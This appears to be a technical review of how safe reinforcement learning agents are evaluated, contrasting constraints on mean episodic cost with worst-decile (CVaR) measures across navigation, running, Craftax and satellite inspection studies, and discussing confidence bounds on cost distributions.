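Ray and colleagues trained agents to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the mean episodic cost at or below 25, which is 2.5% of the steps in an episode. They ranked every agent that exceeded this limit below every agent that met it. They left the choice of limit to the designer, but later work kept 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the benchmark's native cost limit.

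Researchers still commonly judge a policy by its mean cost, even when they have labels for single episodes. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select recorded episodes for training and call an episode unsafe if its own cost exceeds the budget, but they count the trained policy as within budget if its mean cost is.

### What a limit on the mean leaves open

The usual constraint on a policy is $E[C] \le d$, where $C$ is the episodic cost and $d$ is the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this constraint but points out that it does not guarantee that every episode stays within the budget.

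Many algorithms enforce the constraint with a penalty weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. They train the policy to maximise

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d),$$

where $J_R$ is the mean return and $J_C$ the mean cost. If the estimated mean cost is above $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, and if it is below, the algorithm lowers it. Only the mean enters this update. A policy that costs 20 in every episode and a policy that costs 200 in every tenth episode and nothing otherwise both have a mean of 20, so $\lambda$ changes by the same amount. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this weakness "expectation myopia".

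The mean limits how bad the worst episodes can be, because costs are never negative. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of $w$, they contribute $0.1w$ to the mean, so $w$ is at most ten times the mean. With a mean of 25, the worst 10% can average up to 250.

A mean of 2.5 or less therefore also keeps this average within 25, so a designer who cares about the worst episodes could simply set a mean budget of 2.5. But that budget would exclude a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode, even though such a policy never comes near the limit of 25.

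### Measuring the worst tenth

The worst-decile mean is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Statisticians call it the conditional value at risk at 10%, or $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$. For a share $\alpha$ of the worst episodes, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest cost that at least a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. To estimate it from 100 episodes, an evaluator sorts them by cost and averages the ten most expensive:

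$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)} .$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but the mean over its worst 10% of episodes is 100, four times the budget.

Two common shortcuts for computing the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes give wrong answers when many episodes have the same cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 300 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest. Half of the worst 10% then have a cost of 300 and half have a cost of zero, so the correct mean is 150. One shortcut averages all costs at or above the relevant percentile, which is how Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) define CVaR in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. The 90th percentile here is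 zero, so this averages every episode and gives 15. The other shortcut averages only the costs strictly above the percentile and gives 300. Both are correct for smooth distributions, but safe policies often have many episodes with a cost of exactly zero.

The worst-decile mean also ignores how an episode's cost is spread over time. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs. The robot spends up to eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone on one path and at most three on the other. They argue that long violations are more harmful than a few brief ones, and propose a training measure based on the longest run of unsafe steps. An evaluator who shares this concern needs the cost of every step, not just the episode's total.

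### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst-decile mean for five standard algorithms that constrain mean cost. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes with exploration switched off, and counted it as tail-safe if its worst-decile mean was at most 25. They computed the figures for each training run and then averaged them:

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile mean | Multiple of budget |
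|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
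| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these agents is safe in its worst episodes. On PointGoal1, even at the lowest figure, the robot spent about 11% of its time in those episodes inside hazards. The highest figure, 18.2 times the budget, comes from a single training run, but a later comparison in the same paper gives a similar average of 475 over three runs.

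CPO on PointGoal1 is the only entry with a mean cost within the budget. Its worst ten episodes account for 13.9 of its mean of 19, almost three quarters of the total, while the other ninety average less than 6. A reader who saw only the mean would conclude that CPO is safe on this task.

In the other eight rows, the mean cost is already about twice the budget or more, so an ordinary evaluation would also have shown that they were unsafe. CPO barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 where three other algorithms reached about 25. The same pattern appears on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-decile mean of 76, and OQ-SAC had 20 and 204, but both had returns of about zero. In these comparisons, all the navigation agents that were safe on average but unsafe in the tail achieved little.

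The CPO result may also depend on the implementation and training length. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointGoal1 and found mean costs of about 27, 50 and 51. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues used ten million for the Point robot. Longer training might have produced better policies, although three of the algorithms reached high returns without it.

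### Stronger constraints on the same tasks

An obvious response is to constrain the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming analysed 38 archived training runs of methods that were stricter than the standard ones or used information about the tail:

- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict whether a violation lay ahead, and the method put more weight on safety in states where it did.
- In 4 runs, the agent could observe how much of its budget remained, and a penalty replaced its reward once it had overspent.
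- In 12 runs, the algorithm adjusted the penalty weight using the last ten training episodes, based on either their worst-decile mean or their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- In 9 runs, the agent learned a distribution of future costs for each state and action, and the penalty depended on the upper end of this distribution.

The worst-decile mean of ten episodes is the cost of the worst episode, so the penalty weight in some of the 12 runs depended on a very noisy signal.

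All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-decile mean stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies for which Tetteh and Fleming had standardised test results on PointGoal1 was tail-safe, including one trained without a constraint. On PointButton1, the two approaches they tried produced returns near zero and worst-decile means between 200 and 420.

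An agent can give up on the task and still accumulate such high costs, possibly because it comes to rest inside a hazard, where each remaining step adds a cost of 1. In a separate test of OQ-SAC, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated cost over long stretches, which fits this explanation. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie in places the robot needs to pass through, so a penalty on hazards also discourages useful movement.

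Each archived run used one configuration and one seed, but the consistent failure across 38 runs is fairly strong evidence that raising the penalty alone does not work on these tasks at this length of training. The runs do not rule out a tail-safe policy with a high return.

### Running under a speed limit

The results were very different in the running tasks, where each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1 and the budget is again 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which predicts a distribution of future costs, penalises the average of the highest quarter of those predicted costs and explores optimistically during training.

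On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC had a mean return of 2,868 and no cost in any test episode. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher mean return of 3,255, but its mean cost was 308 and its worst-decile mean cost was 597. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four running tasks and in four of five runs on the other, Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a worst-decile mean cost of 28.3.

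This success doesn't depend on the special features of OQ-SAC. Versions without the optimistic exploration, or with a penalty on the mean instead of the upper tail, were also tail-safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them. Ordinary algorithms could also produce tail-safe policies when trained with a lower mean budget. With a budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian did so on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, although they tried only one seed.

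One proposal is that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns in both. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe and had a high return, and on PointGoal2, its safe episodes had returns near zero.

The explanation is plausible, since a runner can avoid all cost by slowing down a little, while a robot in a crowded arena has to find a new path in every layout. But the experiments can't rule out other differences between running and navigation as the cause, because at least one method controlled the tail on every running task and none did on any navigation task.

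### Changing the number of hazards

To compare within one task, Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards and kept everything else fixed, including the training seed:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

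The tail gets worse as hazards are added, except in the row with two hazards, where the agent never learned the task. Each row is a single training run, so an unlucky seed could easily explain this exception and part of the apparent trend. Tetteh and Fleming therefore do not claim a systematic effect.

The agent with one hazard is probably the study's best example of a useful navigation policy that is safe on average but not in its worst episodes. Its worst ten episodes have a mean cost of 40.9, which adds 4.1 to the mean over all 100. The other ninety each have a cost of at most 25, and they would have to average more than 23 to push the overall mean over the budget. However, the violation in the worst ten is much milder than those in the main comparison.

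With two hazards, only six episodes exceeded the budget, but the worst-decile mean implies that their average cost was between 177 and 194. The share of episodes within budget and the size of the worst costs can give opposite impressions of safety, so a report should include both.

### How much ten episodes can reveal

Each worst-decile mean in the study rests on ten episodes per trained policy. The policy with a cost of 300 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest shows how uncertain such estimates are. Its true worst-decile mean is 150. With 20 test episodes, the estimate is the average of the two highest costs, so it can only be 0, 150 or 300. It is 0 whenever none of the 20 episodes has a cost of 300, which happens with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

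The number of expensive episodes follows a binomial distribution, so the same calculation works for other test sizes:

| Test episodes | Episodes averaged | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 120 | 147 | 60% |
| 20 | 2 | 136 | 118 | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | 149 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 21 | practically 0% |

Small tests underestimate the tail on average, and this is true for any cost distribution. The worst-decile mean can also be written as

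$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(C-w,\,0)\big] \right\},$$

and the estimator replaces the expectation with an average over the test episodes. For any fixed $w$, this average is correct in the long run. But the estimator picks the $w$ that makes the expression smallest in this particular sample, so on average the result is at or below the true minimum. In finance, Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, likewise found that inserting estimated parameters into a risk formula leads to a systematic underestimate.

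In the example, the bias has almost vanished by 100 episodes but the standard deviation is still 64, so random error is the bigger problem at that size. It affects the mean just as much here, because all of the cost comes from the rare episodes. The policy's mean cost is 15, yet 36% of tests with 20 episodes would give a mean of zero as well. The difficulty of measuring rare failures is therefore not a reason to prefer the mean.

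This uncertainty matters most for Tetteh and Fleming's results near the budget. The Walker2d policy at 28.3 could easily be tail-safe, and policies slightly below 25 could be unsafe. Averaging over three training runs reduces the uncertainty less than it might, because they tested every policy on the same 100 environment seeds, much as in the swamp maze.

Differences between training runs add uncertainty. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, the three worst-decile means average 475, with a standard deviation of 111. A standard 95% interval for three runs, which assumes roughly normal variation, is about 140 to 810, far above the budget. For OQ-SAC on PointPush1, the average is 204 and the standard deviation is 139, so the same calculation gives an interval from below zero to more than 600. OQ-SAC on PointPush1 was the paper's example of a policy with an acceptable mean and a dangerous tail,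 but three runs are too few to show that this pattern is typical of the method.

### Confidence bounds for the tail

A binomial interval is enough for a hazard rate, but a bound on the worst-decile mean also has to allow for how expensive an unseen failure could be. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, derive a bound that holds for any cost distribution with a known maximum $b$. It starts from the fact that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the test understates the share of episodes above any given cost by at most

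$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound then assumes the worst case, in which a share $\varepsilon$ of all episodes has the maximum cost and the test missed them. If $\alpha > \varepsilon$, this gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,b .$$

With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.122. The missed episodes could fill the entire worst decile, so the bound equals the maximum cost $b$. An evaluator needs about 150 episodes before the bound falls below $b$. In a running task where an episode can cost at most 1,000, even 1,000 episodes without any cost give a bound of 387. Lowering it to 25 would take about 240,000 such episodes.

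Other work uses similar tools. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses bounds by Thomas and Learned-Miller that are tighter than an older one by Brown. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses independent rollouts to compute bounds for the cost of single steps. Its upper bound also divides the error in the estimated distribution by $\alpha$, which makes the error ten times larger for the worst decile.

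When no test episode has any cost, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound. If at most a fraction $3/n$ of episodes have any cost, and each of those has a cost of 1,000, the mean is at most $3{,}000/n$ and the worst-decile mean at most $30{,}000/n$. About 1,200 cost-free episodes are enough to show that the worst-decile mean is at most 25. The general bound is much weaker because it has to hold for every cost level and every distribution at once. Under the rule of three, OQ-SAC's 100 cost-free episodes per policy on HalfCheetah are still consistent with a worst-decile mean of almost 300 for any one policy.

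Showing that a tail is unsafe can be much easier. If more than 10% of all episodes exceed the cost budget of 25, then every episode in the worst decile does, and so does the worst-decile mean. In the hazard-count test, 38 of 100 episodes exceeded the budget with four hazards, 66 with eight and 37 with sixteen. The exact 95% intervals for these shares all start above 27%, so those three policies are almost certainly unsafe in the tail. With one or two hazards, 100 episodes are too few to tell whether the tail is safe.

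Evaluators could also fit a curve to the largest costs and extrapolate. Troop and Godin (2021) do this in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* for very extreme risks, where simple averages have too few data. They also correct a bias that comes from choosing where the tail begins. The method suits smooth distributions with long tails. Chemingui and colleagues warn that costs in safe reinforcement learning often pile up at zero or at a cut-off, which makes the method harder to justify.

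Their own method, which monitors policies during training, avoids fitting the tail by counting cost only up to the budget. It therefore treats costs of 26 and 900 as equal. This is sensible if all breaches are equally unacceptable, but it removes the difference in severity that the worst-decile mean is supposed to capture.

### How many test episodes studies use

Recent studies differ by a factor of 100 in the number of test episodes:

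| Work | Training runs | Test episodes per policy | Episodes in the worst decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| *PowerZooJax* | 5 | 10 to 50 | 1 to 5 |
| Eckel and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 10 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | mostly 3 | 100 | 10 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 | about 13 |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The row for Ji and colleagues refers to their comparison of implementations and assumes that each of their 10 evaluation iterations is one episode. *PowerZooJax* (2026) is a benchmark for controlling electricity systems. Most of these studies did not set out to measure the worst decile, and their tests may be large enough to compare average returns. But ten episodes are too few to estimate the tail reliably. Eckel and colleagues report the mean of the worst half of episodes, which uses 50 of their 100 episodes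 but dilutes rare failures. For the policy with a cost of 300 in 5% of episodes, the mean cost is 30 over the worst half and 150 over the worst decile.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten training runs after checking how the confidence intervals narrowed as they added runs. The intervals shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. This is a good way to choose the number of training runs, but the number of episodes needs a separate check, because adding runs does not make each policy's tail estimate more precise.

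*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint from each training run, then tests that checkpoint on 1,000 episodes. It reports the share of episodes without a violation and the largest violation across each method's 10,000 episodes. The largest violation tends to grow with the number of episodes, so it is only comparable between methods tested on the same number.

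Tests of this size are practical in simulation. A thousand episodes of 1,000 steps take one million steps, which is as many as Tetteh and Fleming used to train most of their policies and a tenth of what Ray and colleagues used for the Point robot.

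## A survival game and a satellite inspection task: what full distributions show

The full distribution of outcomes shows how many episodes went wrong and what happened in the others, which a reader can't tell from the overall mean and the worst-decile mean (the average over the worst 10% of episodes). In two recent studies, looking at the full distribution changes which agent looks best.

### Four ways to discourage killing

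Singh and colleagues trained agents in the survival game Craftax under a rule against killing harmless creatures. The rule conflicts with the reward, because a kill is worth about 2.5 points of return. An agent trained without the rule averaged 37.1 points and killed at least once in 95% of episodes. They compared four ways of teaching restraint:

- The agent pays a fixed penalty for a kill, and the training episode ends there.
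- The agent maximises a weighted sum of reward and kills. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with different weights.
- A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty until the mean number of kills meets a limit.
- The agent has a budget of kills for each episode. A kill within the budget costs a small charge, but no amount of reward makes up for exceeding it.

All agents then played in the shared test environment, which counts every kill without ending the episode. Each setting in the main comparison has about 2,400 test episodes, from three training runs.

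On mean return against mean kills, the four methods coincide. Bringing kills close to zero costs each of them 5 to 6 points of return. This is what theory predicts. Let $d(s,a)$ be the average number of times per episode that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$\text{mean return} = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad \text{mean kills} = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the expected number of kills. Both are linear in $d$, so a suitable weight on kills can reach any of the best trade-offs between them. A per-episode method cannot improve on that. If it had clearly won this comparison, the likely reason would have been poor tuning of the other methods.

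The differences appear in the individual episodes. Singh and colleagues picked three agents with similar returns:

| | Budget of one kill per episode | Lagrange multiplier | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Episodes with at least one kill | 48% or 56% | 48% | 76% |
| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst-decile mean of kills | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

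The paper gives two values for the fraction of the first agent's episodes with at least one kill, 0.48 in the table of per-episode statistics and 0.56 in the table on the cost of compliance. The standard deviation of 0.50 is consistent with either.

With the higher figure, which agent ranks as safer depends on the statistic. If any kill counts as a hazard, the Lagrangian agent is safer, with a hazard rate of 48% against 56%. If one kill is tolerable and a second is not, the budget agent is safer. It often uses its allowance, which makes sense because a kill earns it 2.5 points and loses it only one. Neither agent suits someone who objects to any killing. With a budget of zero, the budget method almost never killed, and its return was 30.9.

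### Averaging before or after applying a utility

A utility function $u$ turns the outcome of an episode into a single number that expresses how good it is. If $G$ is the outcome, such as the pair of return and kills, there are two ways to score a policy:

$$u\big(E[G]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad E\big[u(G)\big].$$

The left expression averages the outcomes and then applies the utility to the average, while the right one applies the utility to each episode's outcome and then averages the results. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but if $u$ has a threshold or is curved, different policies can maximise them.

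*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates this with two objectives and a utility that multiplies them. With a common discount factor left out, a gamble yields either (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and a safe action always yields (1, 1). If the utility applies to the average returns, the gamble scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the safe action scores 1, so the gamble is better. But if it applies to each run, the safe action is better, because the gamble's product is always zero.

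In Craftax, averaging across episodes first lets clean episodes offset bad ones, as a limit on mean cost does in the navigation tasks. With a per-episode budget, each episode must meet the limit on its own.

Singh and colleagues argue for using the per-episode version for ethical violations because good conduct in one episode does not help a creature killed in another. The survey makes a similar argument about medical treatment, where each patient goes through only one episode and does not benefit from a good average.

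However, a limit on the mean does not force an agent to concentrate its violations in a few episodes. The Lagrangian agent exceeded one kill in only 1.3% of episodes, whereas Tetteh and Fleming found heavy tails for Lagrangian methods in navigation. The difference is probably due to the game, which gives agents little incentive to kill more than once. When Singh and colleagues raised the per-episode budget from one to two and then four, the return did not rise (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), although the worst-decile mean rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10.

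The gap is much wider under another rule, which limits how much the agent may harvest. At a return of about 34.5, the budget agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55%. One training run collapsed, so the experiment needs repeating.

### How firm the Craftax comparison is

Despite the similar returns, the fixed-weight agent averages about 0.9 kills per episode, compared with about 0.5 for the other two. These averages come from adding the share of episodes with at least one kill, the share with at least two, and so on. Some of the fixed-weight agent's heavier tail therefore comes from killing more overall. Another fixed-weight agent had a return of 32.9 and a worst-decile mean of 1.18. Linear interpolation between the two fixed-weight agents gives a worst-decile mean of roughly 1.7 at a return of 34.2, still well above the budget agent's 1.04.

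The gap between the budget agent and the Lagrangian agent is small but probably real for the policies tested. The budget agent had more than one kill in roughly 10 of about 2,400 episodes, and the Lagrangian agent in roughly 31 of about 2,400. The exact 95% intervals are 0.2% to 0.8% and 0.9% to 1.8%. A comparison of the training methods themselves has a sample of only three runs per method. Singh and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.5 for the difference in worst-decile means, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 with so few runs.

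The budget agent observes what it has accumulated so far in the episode, so they also checked whether this extra information explained its advantage. They gave a weight-trained agent the same information, and its tail stayed close to that of ordinary weight-trained agents (1.12 against 1.18). This supports the view that the objective explains the advantage. But they compared the agents at returns near 32.7, where few agents kill twice anyway, so the comparison could not have revealed a large effect. All results come from a single game.

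### Losing fewer missions for a lower average

For returns, the bad tail is at the low end. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that has 25 days to inspect objects in low Earth orbit. The spacecraft starts at one of five targets and chooses which to visit next. An ordinary inspection earns the target's value, between 1 and 4 points. Some targets are risky, for example because they tumble. A risky inspection fails 15% of the time. It earns an extra 2.5 points if it succeeds and loses 8 points if it fails.

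For a target worth 2.5 points, the expected reward of a risky inspection is

$$0.85 \times 5 - 0.15 \times 8 = 3.05,$$

or 0.55 more than for an ordinary one. An agent that maximises the mean will therefore take the risk. Abdin's agent predicts a distribution of returns for each possible next target and picks the target with the highest value of

$$\text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}.$$

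The two outcomes of this risky inspection are 13 points apart, so its variance is $13^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85$, or about 21.5. Considered on its own, the inspection stops being worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.026.

Abdin trained three policies for each value of $\lambda$ and tested each on the same 4,000 missions, which makes 12,000 evaluations per setting. A mission counts as a loss if its total return is negative:

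| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 10th percentile | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.3$ | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious setting reduces losses from 12.9% to 7.5% and lowers the mean return by about a quarter. Sampling error is too small to explain the reduction in losses, since the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points even with only 4,000 independent evaluations per setting.

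The most cautious policy has a lower mean return than choosing targets at random, so a reader who saw only the mean returns would conclude that training had failed. But the policy loses only slightly more than half as many missions as random choice.

Reporting the variance along with the mean does not solve the problem. The missions are small enough for Abdin to enumerate every allowed order of visits and compute the highest possible mean return at each level of variance. At a variance of about 20, these reference policies have a mean return of about 7.1, slightly above the cautious policy's 6.66. But they lose 11.6% of missions, and their 10th percentile is −2.49 instead of +2.42. A table with only means and variances would make the reference policies look better.

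The two approaches reduce different parts of the variance. Across many missions, it splits into

$$V[Z] = E\big[V(Z \mid \text{mission})\big] + V\big(E[Z \mid \text{mission}]\big),$$

where $Z$ is the return. The first term measures luck within a mission, which comes from failed and successful inspections. The second measures how much the expected return differs between missions, since some offer more valuable targets than others. The reference policies minimise the sum, and they can lower it by making expected returns more alike without preventing failures. The trained agent penalises the variance it predicts at each decision, which comes mostly from risky inspections.

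### Histograms, cumulative curves and quantiles

A histogram is a good first plot when there are only a few possible outcomes. Kills per episode need only a few bars, and the fixed-weight agent's bars for two kills (12.1%) and three or more (1.7%) are easy to see. For continuous returns, the evaluator has to choose the bar width. Wide bars can hide a small cluster of failures, and narrow ones make random variation look like a real pattern.

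The cumulative curve avoids this choice. For results $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, its height at $x$ is the share of episodes with a result of at most $x$:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : X_i \le x\}.$$

A reader can take several of the usual measures directly from the cumulative distribution curve. For kills, the curve's height at zero is the share of episodes with no kills, so one minus that height is the hazard rate. The value at which the curve reaches a given height is a quantile. In the inspection task, the 10% quantile is −1.21 for the risk-neutral policy and 2.42 for the most cautious one.

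Two cumulative curves also show whether the choice between policies depends on attitude to risk. If one policy's curve of returns is never above another's, its returns fall below any given threshold no more often, so everyone who prefers higher returns should prefer that policy or be indifferent. The curves of the risk-neutral and cautious inspection policies must cross, because the cautious one has the better 10th percentile but the worse mean. Choosing between them therefore requires judging how bad a loss is.

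For kills, a higher curve is better. With the 56% figure, the budget agent's curve starts below the Lagrangian agent's at zero kills (44% against 52%) but is above it at one (99.6% against 98.7%), so the curves cross. With the 48% figure, they start level and the budget agent is at least as good at both points. Whether there is any trade-off between these agents therefore depends on which table's figure is correct.

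Quantiles can be misleading when outcomes are whole numbers. The budget agent's median is zero kills with one figure and one kill with the other, although the two figures differ by only eight percentage points. The 90th percentile is one kill for both the budget and the Lagrangian agent, which hides their difference, while the 99th is one kill for the budget agent and two for the Lagrangian agent. For such data, it is better to report the share of episodes at each count.

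### A band around the whole curve

A cumulative curve from a finite test is an estimate. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, limits how far it can be from the truth at any point. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true curve $F$ satisfies

$$|\hat F(x) - F(x)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95% confidence, the band extends 13.6 percentage points on either side of the curve with 100 episodes, and 2.8 points with 2,400 episodes. The inequality holds for any distribution, provided the episodes are independent and come from the same conditions.

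Because the band covers the whole curve at once, an evaluator can derive limits for many statistics from it without a separate error allowance for each. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues do this for random simulations in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025). In one example, they ran 100 simulations of a coupon-collecting model. The band placed the 30th percentile between 9 and 11, and the mean of the lowest 30% of results between 4.6 and 10.1. For the overall mean, it gave a lower limit of 10.1 but no upper limit, because the results have no known maximum.

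The guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who recomputes the band after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to be wrong. Budde and colleagues solve this by dividing the error allowance among planned looks as the sample grows, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. This allows early stopping but widens the band modestly. With looks at 100 and 400 episodes, the second band would be 8.0 points either side instead of the 6.8 for a single look at 400.

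The DKW band's main weakness is that it has the same width everywhere, although the estimate is much more precise near the ends of the curve. In the Craftax comparison, the band puts the share of episodes with more than one kill at no more than 3.2% for the budget agent and 4.1% for the Lagrangian agent. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the exact binomial intervals for the same counts do not overlap. The binomial interval is better if the evaluator chose a single threshold before the test.

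Other bands vary in width across the distribution. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) compares DKW with the Berk-Jones band, which is typically narrower in the tails and wider in the middle. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes Dümbgen and Wellner's refinement, whose width at the extreme ends shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for DKW. Either band is a better default than DKW for rare violations.

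### Bounding a robot policy's whole performance

Tests on physical robots often have fewer than 50 rollouts, and the evaluator mainly wants to know how bad the policy could be. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, therefore bound the cumulative curve from one side only. They work with policies that learn from human demonstrations, but the method treats the policy as a black box. If higher scores are better, the worst plausible curve is

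$$\bar F(x) = \min\{\hat F(x) + \varepsilon^*,\ 1\},$$

and the true curve lies at or below it everywhere with the chosen confidence.

The one-sided DKW inequality would give the same offset as in Pariente and Indelman's bound on the tail. Vincent and colleagues instead use an older formula by Birnbaum and Tingey, which gives the exact distribution of the largest gap between the two curves when scores are continuous. This makes the bound as tight as a constant offset can be. With 40 rollouts and 95% confidence, it only lowers the offset from 19.4 to 18.9 percentage points, about as much as adding two rollouts would.

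With 50 rollouts, the bound's offset is about 17 percentage points, so the only lower bound the method gives for the worst 17% of rollouts is the lowest possible score. That is enough rollouts to support a claim about the median, but a claim about the worst decile needs around 150, as it does with Pariente and Indelman's bound.

To check the method, they ran policies on five simulated manipulation tasks after changing the colours of objects or scenery. For each task, they divided 4,000 rollouts into 100 groups of 40, computed a bound from each group, and compared it with a curve estimated from 1,000 rollouts. The bounds held in 91% to 97% of groups, depending on the task. With only 100 groups, a true rate of 95% could easily produce a result of 91%. The plain estimates from 40 rollouts were too optimistic about half the time.

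In the physical test, the robot had to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, and each rollout was scored as a success or failure, so the bound on the curve becomes a lower limit on the success rate. With another red object in view, the robot succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts, and the 95% lower limit was 3.5%. When the other objects were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50, with a lower limit of 64.1%. A user who requires a success rate of at least 60% could accept the policy for the second setting but not for the first.

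This success-rate bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence exactly 95% instead of at least 95%. Two laboratories that both see 38 successes can therefore report different limits, between about 64% and 66%. The exact Clopper-Pearson limit is slightly lower on average, but it is always the same for the same data.

These guarantees apply only to the conditions in the test. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down, before testing, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting positions. They warn that even a sunset during testing can break the assumptions, because the lighting changes between rollouts.

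### When the mean is the right target

Averaging is appropriate when good results make up for bad ones. Suppose an operator flies 100 independent missions like Abdin's and cares only about the total return. The risk-neutral policy would collect about 896 points with a standard deviation of 65, and the cautious one about 666 with a standard deviation of 45. By a normal approximation, the risk-neutral policy would have the higher total more than 99% of the time. An operator who has one spacecraft and would lose the contract after a failed mission has good reason to choose the cautious policy, even though the distributions are the same.

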